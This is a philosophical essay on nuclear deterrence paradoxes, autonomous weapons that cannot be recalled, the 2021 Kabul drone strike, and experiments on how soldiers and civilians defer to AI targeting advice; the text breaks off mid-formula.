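Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a country, N, that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail, because leaks or spies would expose it, so N has to really intend to retaliate. If the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating the post-war world. It would also kill many millions of innocent people, and the extra fallout might wipe out the human race. N knows that, if it were attacked, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

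Some invented numbers show the conflict. Let A be the harm of an attack, R the further harm of retaliation, and q₀ and q₁ the chances of an attack without and with a sincere threat. Making the threat lowers the expected harm whenever

q₁(A + R) < q₀A

If A and R are both 100, and the threat cuts the chance of an attack from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected harm falls from 50 to 2. But once an attack has happened, holding back leaves the harm at 100 and retaliating raises it to 200.

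Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts a principle that most people find obvious, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka replied that the principle ignores the effects an intention can have on other people before anyone acts on it. A deterrent intention is unusual because, if it works, the occasion for carrying it out never arises. He restricted the argument to cases where a great deal of harm is at stake and the risk of ending up doing something evil is small. The philosopher Anthony Kenny held to the principle and argued from it that nuclear deterrence is immoral.

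Kavka also noticed that a good leader could not do what his argument recommends. If she is rational and moral, and sees conclusive reasons not to retaliate, she cannot simply resolve to do it. She would first have to make herself a worse person, perhaps through re-education that taught her to put revenge above innocent lives. Or she could hand control to someone known to be vengeful, or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically.

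### Giving the threat to a machine

A doomsday machine retaliates automatically, and nobody can call it off. MacIntosh considers this the weapon's great virtue, since only a weapon that cannot be called off could make a threat of retaliation fully credible. He claims it can arguably be rational and moral to arrange for something that one could not rationally or morally do oneself.

He had set out the reasoning about rationality in an earlier article, *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013). The leader could put on an exoskeleton that she cannot take off and that would force her finger onto the button if the enemy attacked. When it did so, she would not be acting, so nobody could accuse her of acting irrationally. Only her choice to put it on would have to be rational, and at that point the expected harm is 2 instead of 50.

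This answers the charge of irrationality better than the charge of immorality. The same innocent people die whether or not anyone freely chooses to fire, and whoever armed the machine knew that it might kill them. Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking someone's death, as a driver does when speeding to hospital with a sick passenger, from risking becoming someone who kills deliberately, as a mild-mannered youth does by joining a violent gang. This distinction could help MacIntosh somewhat, because a leader who arms a machine is closer to the driver, while one who trains herself to want revenge resembles the youth. If the driver can be justified, perhaps the leader who arms a machine can be too, provided that the chance of it firing is small enough and nothing safer would deter the enemy.

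MacIntosh also writes that the weapons in mutually assured destruction "will activate on provocation no matter what". As far as is publicly known, existing arsenals do not work this way, because people have to give and carry out the orders to launch. If nuclear deterrence has kept the peace, it has done so with people in place who could refuse to launch.

### Carrying out a threat that has failed

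Suppose there is no machine, and the leader has to decide for herself after the enemy's missiles have landed. Retaliating will not bring anyone back. It may not defend her country, if little of it is left, and there will probably be no later enemy to warn. It will kill children in cities whose people never chose the war. She would be committing mass killing to carry out a threat she had made to prevent it.

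In 1984 David Gauthier argued that she should still retaliate. On his view, a rational person judges the course of action as a whole, and if it was best to adopt an intention, it is rational to act on it. Philosophers call this resolute choice. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he defended the general idea using a puzzle of Kavka's. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. Kavka thought drinking it would be irrational, since it would only make you ill. But if you know you won't drink it, you can't form the intention, and you lose the million. Gauthier concluded that a rational person drinks the toxin. Bratman disagreed with him about the puzzle, so one can accept Bratman's account of plans without accepting resolute choice.

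David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, objected that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two acts, and that one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. In a true case of Kavka's paradox, Lewis thought, the leader should form the intention but not carry it out. However, forming the intention may cause her to retaliate.

By 1994 Gauthier had given up the nuclear part of his argument, though MacIntosh's chapter cites the 1984 version without mentioning this. The person who drinks the toxin is still better off than if she had never committed to drinking it, because a million dollars is worth a day's illness, but a leader who retaliates is worse off than if she had never made the threat. She has learned from its failure that making it was a mistake, however reasonable it seemed. Gauthier still accepted threats that would hurt the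 person carrying them out, if they belonged to a wider policy. A company that always retaliates when competitors cut prices may lose money on one occasion and gain from the policy as a whole. But nothing could make up for carrying out what he called an apocalyptic threat, which would require the person who made it to bring utter disaster on herself if it failed. He decided that a rational person could not sincerely make one.

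MacIntosh thinks neither of Gauthier's theories works. Once the enemy has attacked, or a partner has kept their side of a bargain, the person who made the commitment still has her old desires, and they now favour abandoning it. Others can foresee this, so the commitment never influences them. His solution is for her desires to change when she makes the commitment. A leader who wanted to minimise all harm would come to want to minimise all harm except the harm needed to carry out a threat she had to make. If deterrence failed, she would then retaliate because she wanted to. MacIntosh argues that a fully rational person's desires would change in this way by themselves, much as beliefs respond to evidence. She would drop the commitment only if she learned that it had rested on a false assumption, such as that a threat could influence this enemy.

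Lewis anticipated this kind of reply. He granted that a newly implanted desire would make retaliation rational in a minimal sense, but said that it might conflict with everything else the leader wanted. He also pointed out that the argument concerns only rationality and leaves the moral paradox unresolved. The moral paradox is the bigger problem for MacIntosh's defence of autonomous weapons, which assumes that whoever launches them has morally approvable goals. A leader who has come to value retaliation even though it would kill millions of innocent people no longer seems to have such goals. Kavka would say that she had corrupted herself, even if she had excellent reasons for doing so.

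Lewis also doubted that real leaders ever face the paradox. After a nuclear attack, a commander would not know how much of her country had survived, how many missiles the enemy had left or whether a limited counterattack might stop the war. She could therefore intend to retaliate only if it seemed right at the time, and only as far as seemed right. Lewis thought this would be enough to deter any enemy. Kavka also accepted that few real situations would meet his conditions, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative. If they are right, a country can deter an attack while leaving the final decision open.

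### False alarms

The game theorists Brams and Kilgour held that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if prior commitments guarantee the retaliation. A doomsday machine would provide that guarantee, but it might also retaliate when nobody had attacked.

In the invented example, suppose the leader is bluffing and would never retaliate, and her enemy's doubts raise the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. The expected harm is then 3, compared with 2 for the machine. If the machine has even a 0.5 per cent chance of firing at a false alarm, and the enemy fires back, its expected harm rises by 0.005 × 200 = 1, to 3, and it no longer has an advantage. MacIntosh accepts that such a threat is permissible only if the weapon is extremely unlikely to go off by accident. He suggests that a very sophisticated artificial intelligence might control the weapon more safely than people, because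 the task requires processing so much information so quickly.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In 1999 he explained to David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as the flare of rocket engines. Petrov's job was to pass on warnings, and he could not launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for radar to confirm it, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war, but a machine that retaliated on the satellites' signal alone would have started one.

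Petrov relied on his idea of what a real attack would look like, which was not part of the satellite data. An AI system today could probably draw the same inference, and a programmer who had thought of it could have written it as a simple rule in 1983. But nobody can test such a system against real nuclear attacks, and its designers would have to foresee unusual cases they had never seen.

The Soviet Union built something close to a doomsday machine. Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes a system called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985 after Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic version. In a crisis, the leadership could switch it on. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the high command failed, the decision passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit firing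 orders to the nuclear missiles. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders do not know how much of it is now automatic.

Because Perimeter waited for explosions, a false warning like Petrov's would not have set it off. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on it, argued that it also made a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who doubted a warning could switch it on and give themselves more time to reconsider. It was not much of a commitment in Gauthier's sense, though, because the Soviet government kept it secret, and a threat cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

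### Signing the decision in advance

A commander can also deliberate before an attack and write down the result. Kate Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls this an advance control directive. She intends it for weapons that act too fast for a person to follow, so slowly that attention lapses, or in too many places at once. People cannot reason carefully about morality as fast as a machine acts, so she proposes that they do it outside the time pressure of the operation.

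The commander would first work with lawyers, engineers and operational experts in simulations that slow down a fast engagement or speed up a slow one. After seeing how the weapon behaves, she would decide what it may and may not do. The directive would describe the weapon's capabilities and weaknesses, the conditions it is meant for, the permitted missions, her goals and tolerance of risk, and who is responsible for what. During the mission, software would compare the situation with the scenarios in the directive and deliver a record once contact resumed. Devitt argues that an autonomous weapon should have a directive if its use is justified, but she does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

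The model is the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding if they can no longer speak for themselves. Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that these documents fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because real illnesses develop in ways that patients did not imagine. War is unlikely to be more predictable. Devitt answers that engineers can restrict a weapon to functions that people can plan for.

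Consent is a deeper difficulty. A patient's directive has authority because it concerns her own body, and it mostly tells doctors what not to do, whereas a commander's directive authorises violence against somebody else. Devitt considers the narrower objection that the commander is not putting herself at risk, and replies that the commander risks legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. Those risks may make the commander more careful, but they do not mean that the target has consented.

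The philosopher Thomas Hurka has argued that soldiers who enlist give up their right not to be killed by enemy soldiers, which would be somewhat closer to consent. But his argument is doubtful for conscripts and does not cover bystanders, and a soldier who surrenders regains that right. The permission to kill has to come from somewhere else, such as the target's liability, and the commander's signature cannot create it.

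The medical comparison is more useful as a standard for good deliberation. Devitt notes that a directive carries more legal weight if the patient understood her options and discussed them repeatedly with experts than if she had a single conversation. By the same standard, a commander who signed after hearing only part of the facts would not have made a responsible decision. However, a patient's directive guides a doctor or relative at the bedside, who can see when the situation is not one the patient had in mind. A weapon out of contact has nobody in that position, and Devitt says it will be unable to reconsider what the commander authorised.

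### How much carries over to ordinary weapons

Deterrence works only on people who know about a threat and can avoid it by behaving differently. The rocket crew under the trees do not know that a munition is circling above them, so its lack of an abort button cannot influence what they do. A record of successful strikes might discourage other crews, but it would do so just as well if the operators could have called those strikes off.

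Some conventional weapons do back up a known threat. A navy might announce that automatic guns will fire on any aircraft that comes within a certain distance of its ships. Gauthier's later theory supports this better than it supports nuclear retaliation, because the navy can repeat the threat many times and gain from the policy even if carrying out the threat sometimes leaves it worse off. But he considered only whether such policies are prudent, not whether they are moral or legal. The threat also cannot deter the pilot of a lost airliner who never received the warning.

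Even then, the navy could fit an abort button and keep it secret. Kavka ruled out bluffing by assuming the enemy would find out. That assumption is plausible for a superpower's plans after decades of espionage, but less so for a setting in one ship's software. The bluff would weaken only if the crew called off attacks often enough for the enemy to notice.

MacIntosh's view of landmines suggests that a commitment not to reconsider should also have a time limit. He defends landmines, and autonomous weapons that guard remote installations, as long as they are very unlikely to hurt anyone but the enemy. But he says it is a mistake to lay mines that cannot be deactivated when everyone can predict that the war will end.

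With most battlefield weapons, then, a commander can justify ruling out reconsideration only by claiming that her judgment was better beforehand. To support that claim, she would need to say before the launch which later doubts would be temptations and which would be reasons to stop.

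## What should count as a reason to call off the killing?

During an attack, an operator may see a bus pull up beside the target. She may also feel sick at what is about to happen, or come to think that killing is worse than she had supposed. MacIntosh argues that new facts can oblige her to abort, but that compassion or horror she predicted at launch cannot, because she already took it into account. He accepts that a new moral insight can also be a reason to abort, but would allow for one only where there is evidence in advance that the situation is morally new.

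### New facts

MacIntosh gives the example of an attack that turns out to threaten many more people than the planner expected. In the farmland, those people might be a family sheltering behind the rocket launcher. Whether their presence is reason enough to abort depends on how many bystanders the commander had allowed for and how much the launcher matters. Surrender is simpler, because if the crew walk out with their hands up, they are no longer liable to be killed, however useful their deaths would be.

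An attack can also lose its purpose while the weapon is in the air. In the earlier example of bombing a bridge to end a siege, the siege might end before the planes arrive. The people on the bridge would still be enemy soldiers, but killing them would no longer save anyone. A camera pointed at the bridge could not show that the siege had ended, so the news would have to come by radio.

One test of whether a new fact should stop an attack is whether the commander would have authorised the attack had she known that fact. The test needs an exception for costs she can no longer avoid. Israel Hayom's *Israel did everything possible to avoid civilian casualties in Gaza* (2021) reports that the Israeli military fired five of its most valuable missiles, learned that there might be no combatants at the target, and diverted them. The missiles' price might have been a reason not to fire them, but it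 was no reason to let them hit, because the military had lost them either way.

Foreseeing that something might happen is no reason to ignore it when it does, and this applies to feelings too. If a commander put the chance of a bus stopping beside the target at 5 per cent, her calculation included only a twentieth of the harm. Once the bus is there, she has to count all of it.

Armed forces sometimes divert a weapon because of something they notice after launch. BBC's *How "shift cold" works* quotes the US Defense Department's account of a drone attack on an Islamic State checkpoint near Shaddadi, Syria, on 9 September 2015. A motorcycle approached the checkpoint after the drone had released its weapon, so the crew steered the weapon into an empty field. In an undated statement in Ynet News' *IDF releases footage*, the Israeli military described diverting a munition after noticing a group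 of civilians near a Hamas member.

But on 26 March 2018, a British drone fired at an Islamic State vehicle in eastern Syria and killed a motorcyclist who crossed the target area at the last minute, according to BBC's *Syria war*. These reports don't show how often crews divert a weapon in time. The accounts of successful diversions also come from the armed forces themselves, which have more reason to publicise a diversion than a missed chance to make one.

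### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In late August 2021, the United States was evacuating people from Kabul airport. A suicide bomber there had killed 13 American troops and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. The U.S. military had as many as six drones watching a suspected Islamic State compound when a white Corolla stopped there on the morning of 29 August (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

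The table combines the military's timeline with details from two New York Times reports, *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) and *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023). Both reports are based on records that the newspaper sued to obtain.

| Local time | What happened | How the strike team understood it |
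|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | The Corolla stopped at the compound and its occupants collected a bag | A visit to attack planners, who handed over explosives |
| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men loaded containers into the boot | More explosives |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backed into a walled courtyard about 3 km from the airport, and a man approached it | A staging point and a second plotter |
| Around then | New intelligence indicated that the airport attack would not come until the next day | A danger of losing the car if they waited |
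| About 2½ minutes before impact | A short, blurred figure appeared beside a taller one | Nobody noticed a child |
| About 21 seconds before impact | The drone probably fired its missile | Two men present and no civilians |
| 4:53 p.m. | The missile hit the car | An attack prevented |

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The bag held his boss's laptop, the containers probably held water, and the courtyard was at his home. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. According to CIVIC (2021), a group that campaigns for the protection of civilians, one of the children, Hayat, was two.

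The delay to the expected attack emerged before the launch, and it was the kind of new fact that MacIntosh thinks can oblige someone to stop. It weakened the case for firing into a courtyard at that moment, since the team could have kept following the car. But Khan cites only one witness for the delay, and the team feared losing a car that could reach the airport within minutes.

The children were visible before the launch too. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found that the video showed a child in the strike zone two minutes beforehand, but he called this "100% not obvious" (Euronews, *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, 2021). Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that, by his account, four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before launch. It asks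 why nobody had the job of looking for children after two decades of strikes that had killed them.

The clearest warning came after the missile was in the air. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that the CIA sent an urgent message that civilians were likely in the area, possibly including children in the car. Three people familiar with the events told them the message arrived seconds before impact. Even if it had reached the crew at once, they would have needed somewhere safe to send the missile. There was an empty field near Shaddadi, but the courtyard in Kabul was in a crowded neighbourhood, and the footage shows children in the street outside.

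Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom were directly involved in the strike. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises the findings that the strike team genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat and broke no law. Said blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new information so that it fits an existing belief). He recommended procedures to counter that bias, better sharing of information during operations and a review of how teams check for civilians.

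A rule requiring someone to look again before impact might not have saved the family, because the team had already watched the car for eight hours. Each new observation could have made the team doubt that this was the right Corolla, but they took that as settled and asked only what the driver was up to. New facts can be a reason to stop only if the people watching accept that the original decision could be wrong.

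### Feelings the commander saw coming

MacIntosh's case for discounting foreseen feelings is convincing in simple examples. A surgeon who knows she will feel queasy at the first incision has no reason to stop when the queasiness comes. Similarly, the commander who expected to pity the rocket crew learns nothing new about them if she does pity them an hour later.

However, a feeling can be evidence even if the commander knew that it might come. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more often people feel horror at attacks that are wrong than at attacks that are right. Write W for the attack being wrong, R for its being right and H for the operator's horror. By Bayes' theorem,

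P(W | H) = P(H | W)P(W) / [P(H | W)P(W) + P(H | R)P(R)]

Suppose the chance that the attack is wrong is 5 per cent. If the operator was certain to feel horror whether the attack was right or wrong, her horror leaves the chance at 5 per cent, as MacIntosh would expect. But if she feels horror at 90 per cent of wrong attacks and only 30 per cent of right ones, her horror raises the chance to about 14 per cent, which would have been enough to justify an abort in the earlier worked example. If she feels horror at 60 per cent of right attacks instead of 30, the chance rises only to about 7 per cent, which would not have been enough.

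Horror could be informative because people often notice more than they can put into words. An operator may feel uneasy because a figure on the screen runs like a small child, before she has consciously recognised a child. But her feelings may also depend on things that have no bearing on whether the attack is right, such as how sharp the picture is or whether the people in it look like her relatives. An army would need to know how reliably its operators' horror signals a real mistake, and MacIntosh offers no evidence on that.

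The claim that the commander already took the feeling into account could also mean two things. She may have counted the operator's distress among the attack's harms, or she may have given proper weight to the deaths that cause the distress. A planner who writes "the operator will find this upsetting" has done only the first. If the commander gave the deaths too little weight, the operator's horror may be a response to that mistake.

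Nussbaum's work on emotion supports this objection. In *Compassion*, a later chapter, she criticises people who defend a role for sympathy in public decisions while conceding that it is the opposite of reason. She thinks compassion contains the judgments that somebody is suffering seriously, that they don't deserve it, and that they matter. An operator can examine the judgments behind her pity. She may pity the crew because they are conscripts, which the commander may have known and weighed. But she may pity one of them because he seems to be wounded and unable to fight, which the commander may not have known.

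MacIntosh could reply that a feeling that corrects the planner's values is a moral insight and should be treated as one. But an operator in the last minute of an attack may not be able to tell whether her horror is the mistake she was warned about or an insight the planner lacked. If she has been ordered to ignore the horror she was told to expect, she might ignore a moral insight as well.

### The enemy off guard

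In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer collected soldiers' accounts of having an enemy in their sights and not wanting to shoot. George Orwell, in the Spanish Civil War, saw a half-dressed man running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but this man looked to him like a fellow creature. In the First World War, the British officer Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he gave the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. The Italian officer Emilio Lussu watched an Austrian light a cigarette and could not bring himself to fire. He offered the rifle to his corporal, who also refused.

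Walzer thought the rules of war allowed firing, because an enemy soldier remains a legitimate target while he bathes or smokes. These soldiers also did not learn a new fact of the kind MacIntosh describes. A man holding up his trousers is no threat for the next minute, but he may be back at his rifle within the hour.

MacIntosh discounts feelings that were foreseen, but nothing suggests that soldiers like Orwell expected to feel reluctant. A modern commander could. Drone crews may watch a man for hours while he eats, smokes and plays with his children, and an air force can predict that some crew members will become reluctant to kill him. If foreseen feelings never count, reluctance that might have been a reason for Orwell stops being one for a drone operator simply because her commander predicted it. That can't be right, because a prediction doesn't change whether the man's defencelessness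 counts against killing him.

The accounts give different reasons for the reluctance. Graves seems to have objected only to firing the shot himself, which did not help the German. Lussu thought leading men into battle was different from killing a lone man, which he felt would be murder. That is a moral claim, and his corporal's refusal lends it some support. Orwell added that he was a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench.

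A defender of MacIntosh could say that the Austrian Lussu spared might have killed several Italians the next day. This objection is serious when the enemy will soon be dangerous again and nobody can capture him, but much weaker when killing him would make little difference to the fighting. The soldier can't tell from the feeling alone which situation he is in, but it gives him a reason to ask whether this death is necessary.

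### Mercy and moral insight

MacIntosh attributes to Nussbaum and others the view that every action is also an opportunity to learn about morality. For example, someone might plan to kill because justice seems to require it, then find that she cannot face doing it and decide that mercy would be better. She now thinks any death is worse than she had believed, though she expects no more deaths than before. If an autonomous weapon does the killing, she may never learn this.

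*Equity and Mercy* (Nussbaum, 1993) is about punishment. It describes an ancient Greek idea of justice as balance, on which a wrong calls for a penalty of matching size, whatever the wrongdoer knew or intended. On this view, Oedipus must suffer for killing his father, even though he did not know who the man was. Nussbaum contrasts this with Aristotle's notion of equity, which corrects a general law when it fits a particular case badly, and with the Roman philosopher Seneca's defence of mercy. A merciful judge still finds the offender guilty, but she tries to understand his life as a reader follows a character in a novel, sees how circumstances helped make him what he is, and gives him a lighter sentence than his crime would allow.

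The philosopher Ransome points out that mercy in this sense appears to conflict with justice, because justice requires a penalty proportionate to the crime and mercy means imposing less. Mercy of this kind is also hard to apply in war, because an army does not attack a rocket crew to punish it, so there is no sentence to reduce.

Nussbaum's judge also differs from MacIntosh's killer in that she changes her mind because she learns about one offender, while the killer changes hers about death in general. In war, the closest equivalent to Nussbaum's mercy might be sparing a man after learning that his officers forced him to load the rockets. MacIntosh has less reason to resist this kind of mercy. In another of his cases, an attacker knows that one enemy is a father, another a psychopath and a third unlikely to harm anyone again. MacIntosh thinks she should choose carefully whom to kill and whom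 only to injure.

MacIntosh accepts that killers sometimes learn something about morality from killing. For those cases, he says, people should keep the ability to recall the weapon, or build one that can learn from the experience and perhaps abort by itself. But he thinks many killings will offer no new lesson, for instance because the person responsible already knows how horrible killing is. He sees no need to allow for a new moral insight without evidence that the situation is morally new.

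Evidence of an insight is hard to get before the insight itself, because anyone who knew what she was going to learn would already have learned it. But an army could look for signs that an insight is likely, such as an operator who has never killed anyone, a new weapon or type of target, or disagreement among the commander's advisers about whether the attack is justified. Experience is a less reliable sign that there is nothing left to learn, because someone who has ordered a hundred strikes may understand the horror of killing very well or may have stopped noticing it.

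### Learning afterwards

MacIntosh adds that moral learning can happen after the target dies. The people responsible could visit the scene, interview witnesses and the relatives of the dead, or study film of the attack. They would keep the benefit of the strike and still learn something for future decisions. He recommends this for the squeamish officer who would otherwise call off a justified attack.

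If a later inquiry finds that the attack was wrong, future targets may benefit, but the person killed does not. MacIntosh would answer that the launcher has to act on what she can expect at the time, and that a target who really is liable has not been wronged. But that assumes the attack was justified, which is what the inquiry is supposed to test. An operator can also learn from an attack she calls off. She can study the film, talk to her commander and perhaps strike the next day. Killing first and inquiring later is better only when the opportunity is unlikely to return and delay would do great harm.

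Kabul also shows that an army may be slow to recognise a mistake, even with film and witnesses. Analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes, and within three hours they concluded that at least three children were dead, according to Khan. Three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called it "righteous". The military admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published its own investigation, and released the video only after the newspaper sued.

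The Pentagon drew some lessons, and in August 2022 it announced a plan that included training against cognitive bias and special teams to assess harm to civilians. But Hadley (2021) reported in *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says* that two senior commanders made no recommendations about accountability when they reviewed the inspector general's report. By January 2023, none of Ahmadi's surviving relatives had received any money from the US government for the strike.

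### Are the two mistakes equally bad?

An operator can make two mistakes. She can kill someone she should have spared, or she can call off an attack that was justified. Hardly anyone would accept a 51 per cent chance that Ahmadi was a bomber as enough to justify killing him, even if he had been alone in the car. But it would have been enough if the two mistakes were equally bad, because the operator should then fire whenever the target was more likely than not to be the right one.

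One explanation is that people have a right not to be killed, and that an army may not trade this right for a military gain. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), described rights as side constraints, which limit what someone may do in pursuit of a goal and are not goods to be maximised. On this view, no number of destroyed rocket launchers would make up for deliberately killing an innocent farmer. Ahmadi had the same right, however suspicious his car looked from the air. The strike team's honest mistake may reduce their blame, but it does not mean they did him no wrong.

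A false abort can cost lives too. If the Corolla had carried a bomb, calling off the strike might have led to another massacre at the airport, and the people there also had a right not to be killed. Defenders of the asymmetry answer that the bomber would have violated that right, whereas the United States would only have failed to prevent the violation. Many people think it is worse to kill than to let someone die, but few think it is so much worse that no number of deaths could justify killing one person to prevent them. A rule against taking any risk of killing an innocent person would forbid nearly every strike in an inhabited place.

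A more moderate version allows some risk but requires high confidence before an attack. The Kabul team needed "reasonable certainty", while many other American strikes required "near certainty", as Just Security notes. Neither standard is defined as a probability, but requiring "near certainty" clearly means accepting more false aborts to avoid wrongful killings.

Another reason for the asymmetry doesn't depend on rights, so MacIntosh could accept it. An army can often correct a false abort by attacking later, but it can never correct a killing. This reason is weaker when the army can't wait, as with a car bomb on its way to the airport, than when it can, as with the checkpoint near Shaddadi, which would probably still have been there the next morning.

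If wrongly killing is a worse mistake than wrongly aborting, an operator should be allowed to abort once her confidence falls below the level she would have needed to launch, without having to prove that the target is innocent. Unease that she cannot explain may not lower her confidence that far, but it is a good enough reason to take another look if little would be lost by having the munition circle again.

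## How well do people reconsider under pressure?

Having a person reconsider a decision to kill helps only if she prevents more harm than she causes. Psychologists have tested this in simulated attacks, and official inquiries have reconstructed what people knew before some real attacks and how long they had to decide.

### Changing one's mind on a robot's advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. Each trial began with eight pictures shown for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemy fighters and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers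 reminded participants that mistakes could kill children but did not tell them that the robot's opinions were random.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about killing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

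When the robot disagreed, the online group ended up less accurate than a coin toss, which would have been right half the time. When it agreed, participants almost always kept their answer and became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right and the robot had told them it could be wrong. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 65 per cent of disagreements with a machine that only displayed text, and in 68 per cent with a talking humanoid.

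The participants took some care over changing their answers. They were less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", and less willing to change a right answer than a wrong one. Those who resisted the robot had started out more confident than those who gave in. But the participants could not check their answers, because the symbols had gone, and nobody told them after a trial whether they had been right.

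Whether these results count against human review, as is often claimed, depends on the alternative. Averaged over agreements and disagreements with the robot, people's final answers were right about 63 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 53 per cent online. They did worse than they had alone, but better than the robot, which was right half the time. The experiments therefore show an unreliable machine making human judgment worse. They do not test MacIntosh's fear that a person would make a reliable machine's decisions worse.

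Holbrook and colleagues also point out that their task does not resemble real target identification and was not especially stressful. They say future studies should include people with relevant expertise, such as soldiers.

### What soldiers and cadets do

More recent experiments with military participants found much less deference. The largest study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a replica of a real targeting system. It included two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the study's three authors, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would do a lot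 of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

This undermines the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. It does not show that they review its suggestions well, because someone who distrusts software may reject good targets along with bad ones. People may also be more careful when they know researchers are watching, as a reader of Schneier's blog suggested.

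Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, ten rounds of a task in which they had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then usually offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

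The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had "undergone extensive testing and training" as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI mattered little. Their military education may explain these results, but so may the kind of person who gets into West Point, or the timing, since the public sample dates from 2022, three years before the cadets took the test.

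Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably misleading. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but they list 516 such trials for the cadets. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. The count therefore seems to treat cadets as rejecting correct advice when they had already answered correctly.

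The public sample came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would be impressed by it without knowing enough to see its limits. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answer, either to match the AI's advice or to depart from it, 20 per cent of the time. The estimate was 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

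Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Many participants also had little reason to trust their own judgment over the machine's. In untimed practice rounds they identified only 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 77 per cent for the West Point cadets.

People can also make serious mistakes while ignoring the machine. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, put 81 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen in charge of a simulated remote-controlled gun. They watched videos of a person who produced either a weapon or a harmless object, which software labelled correctly, wrongly or not at all. The object significantly affected whether participants made the right decision, but the label did not. For a figure in military clothing with a wrong label,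 the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent if he held a rifle and 32 per cent if he held an unusually shaped camera. In blurred video, the figures were 87 and 20 per cent. Participants usually shot the man with the camera, and correct labels did not reliably stop them. They remained confident even when they were wrong, and were more confident with blurred video than with clear video.

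### When second thoughts are better than first thoughts

Whether a second look improves accuracy depends on how good the first one was. Suppose that a share a of first answers is right, and that the reviewer overturns a share w of the wrong answers and a share r of the right ones. Accuracy changes by

(1 − a)w − ar

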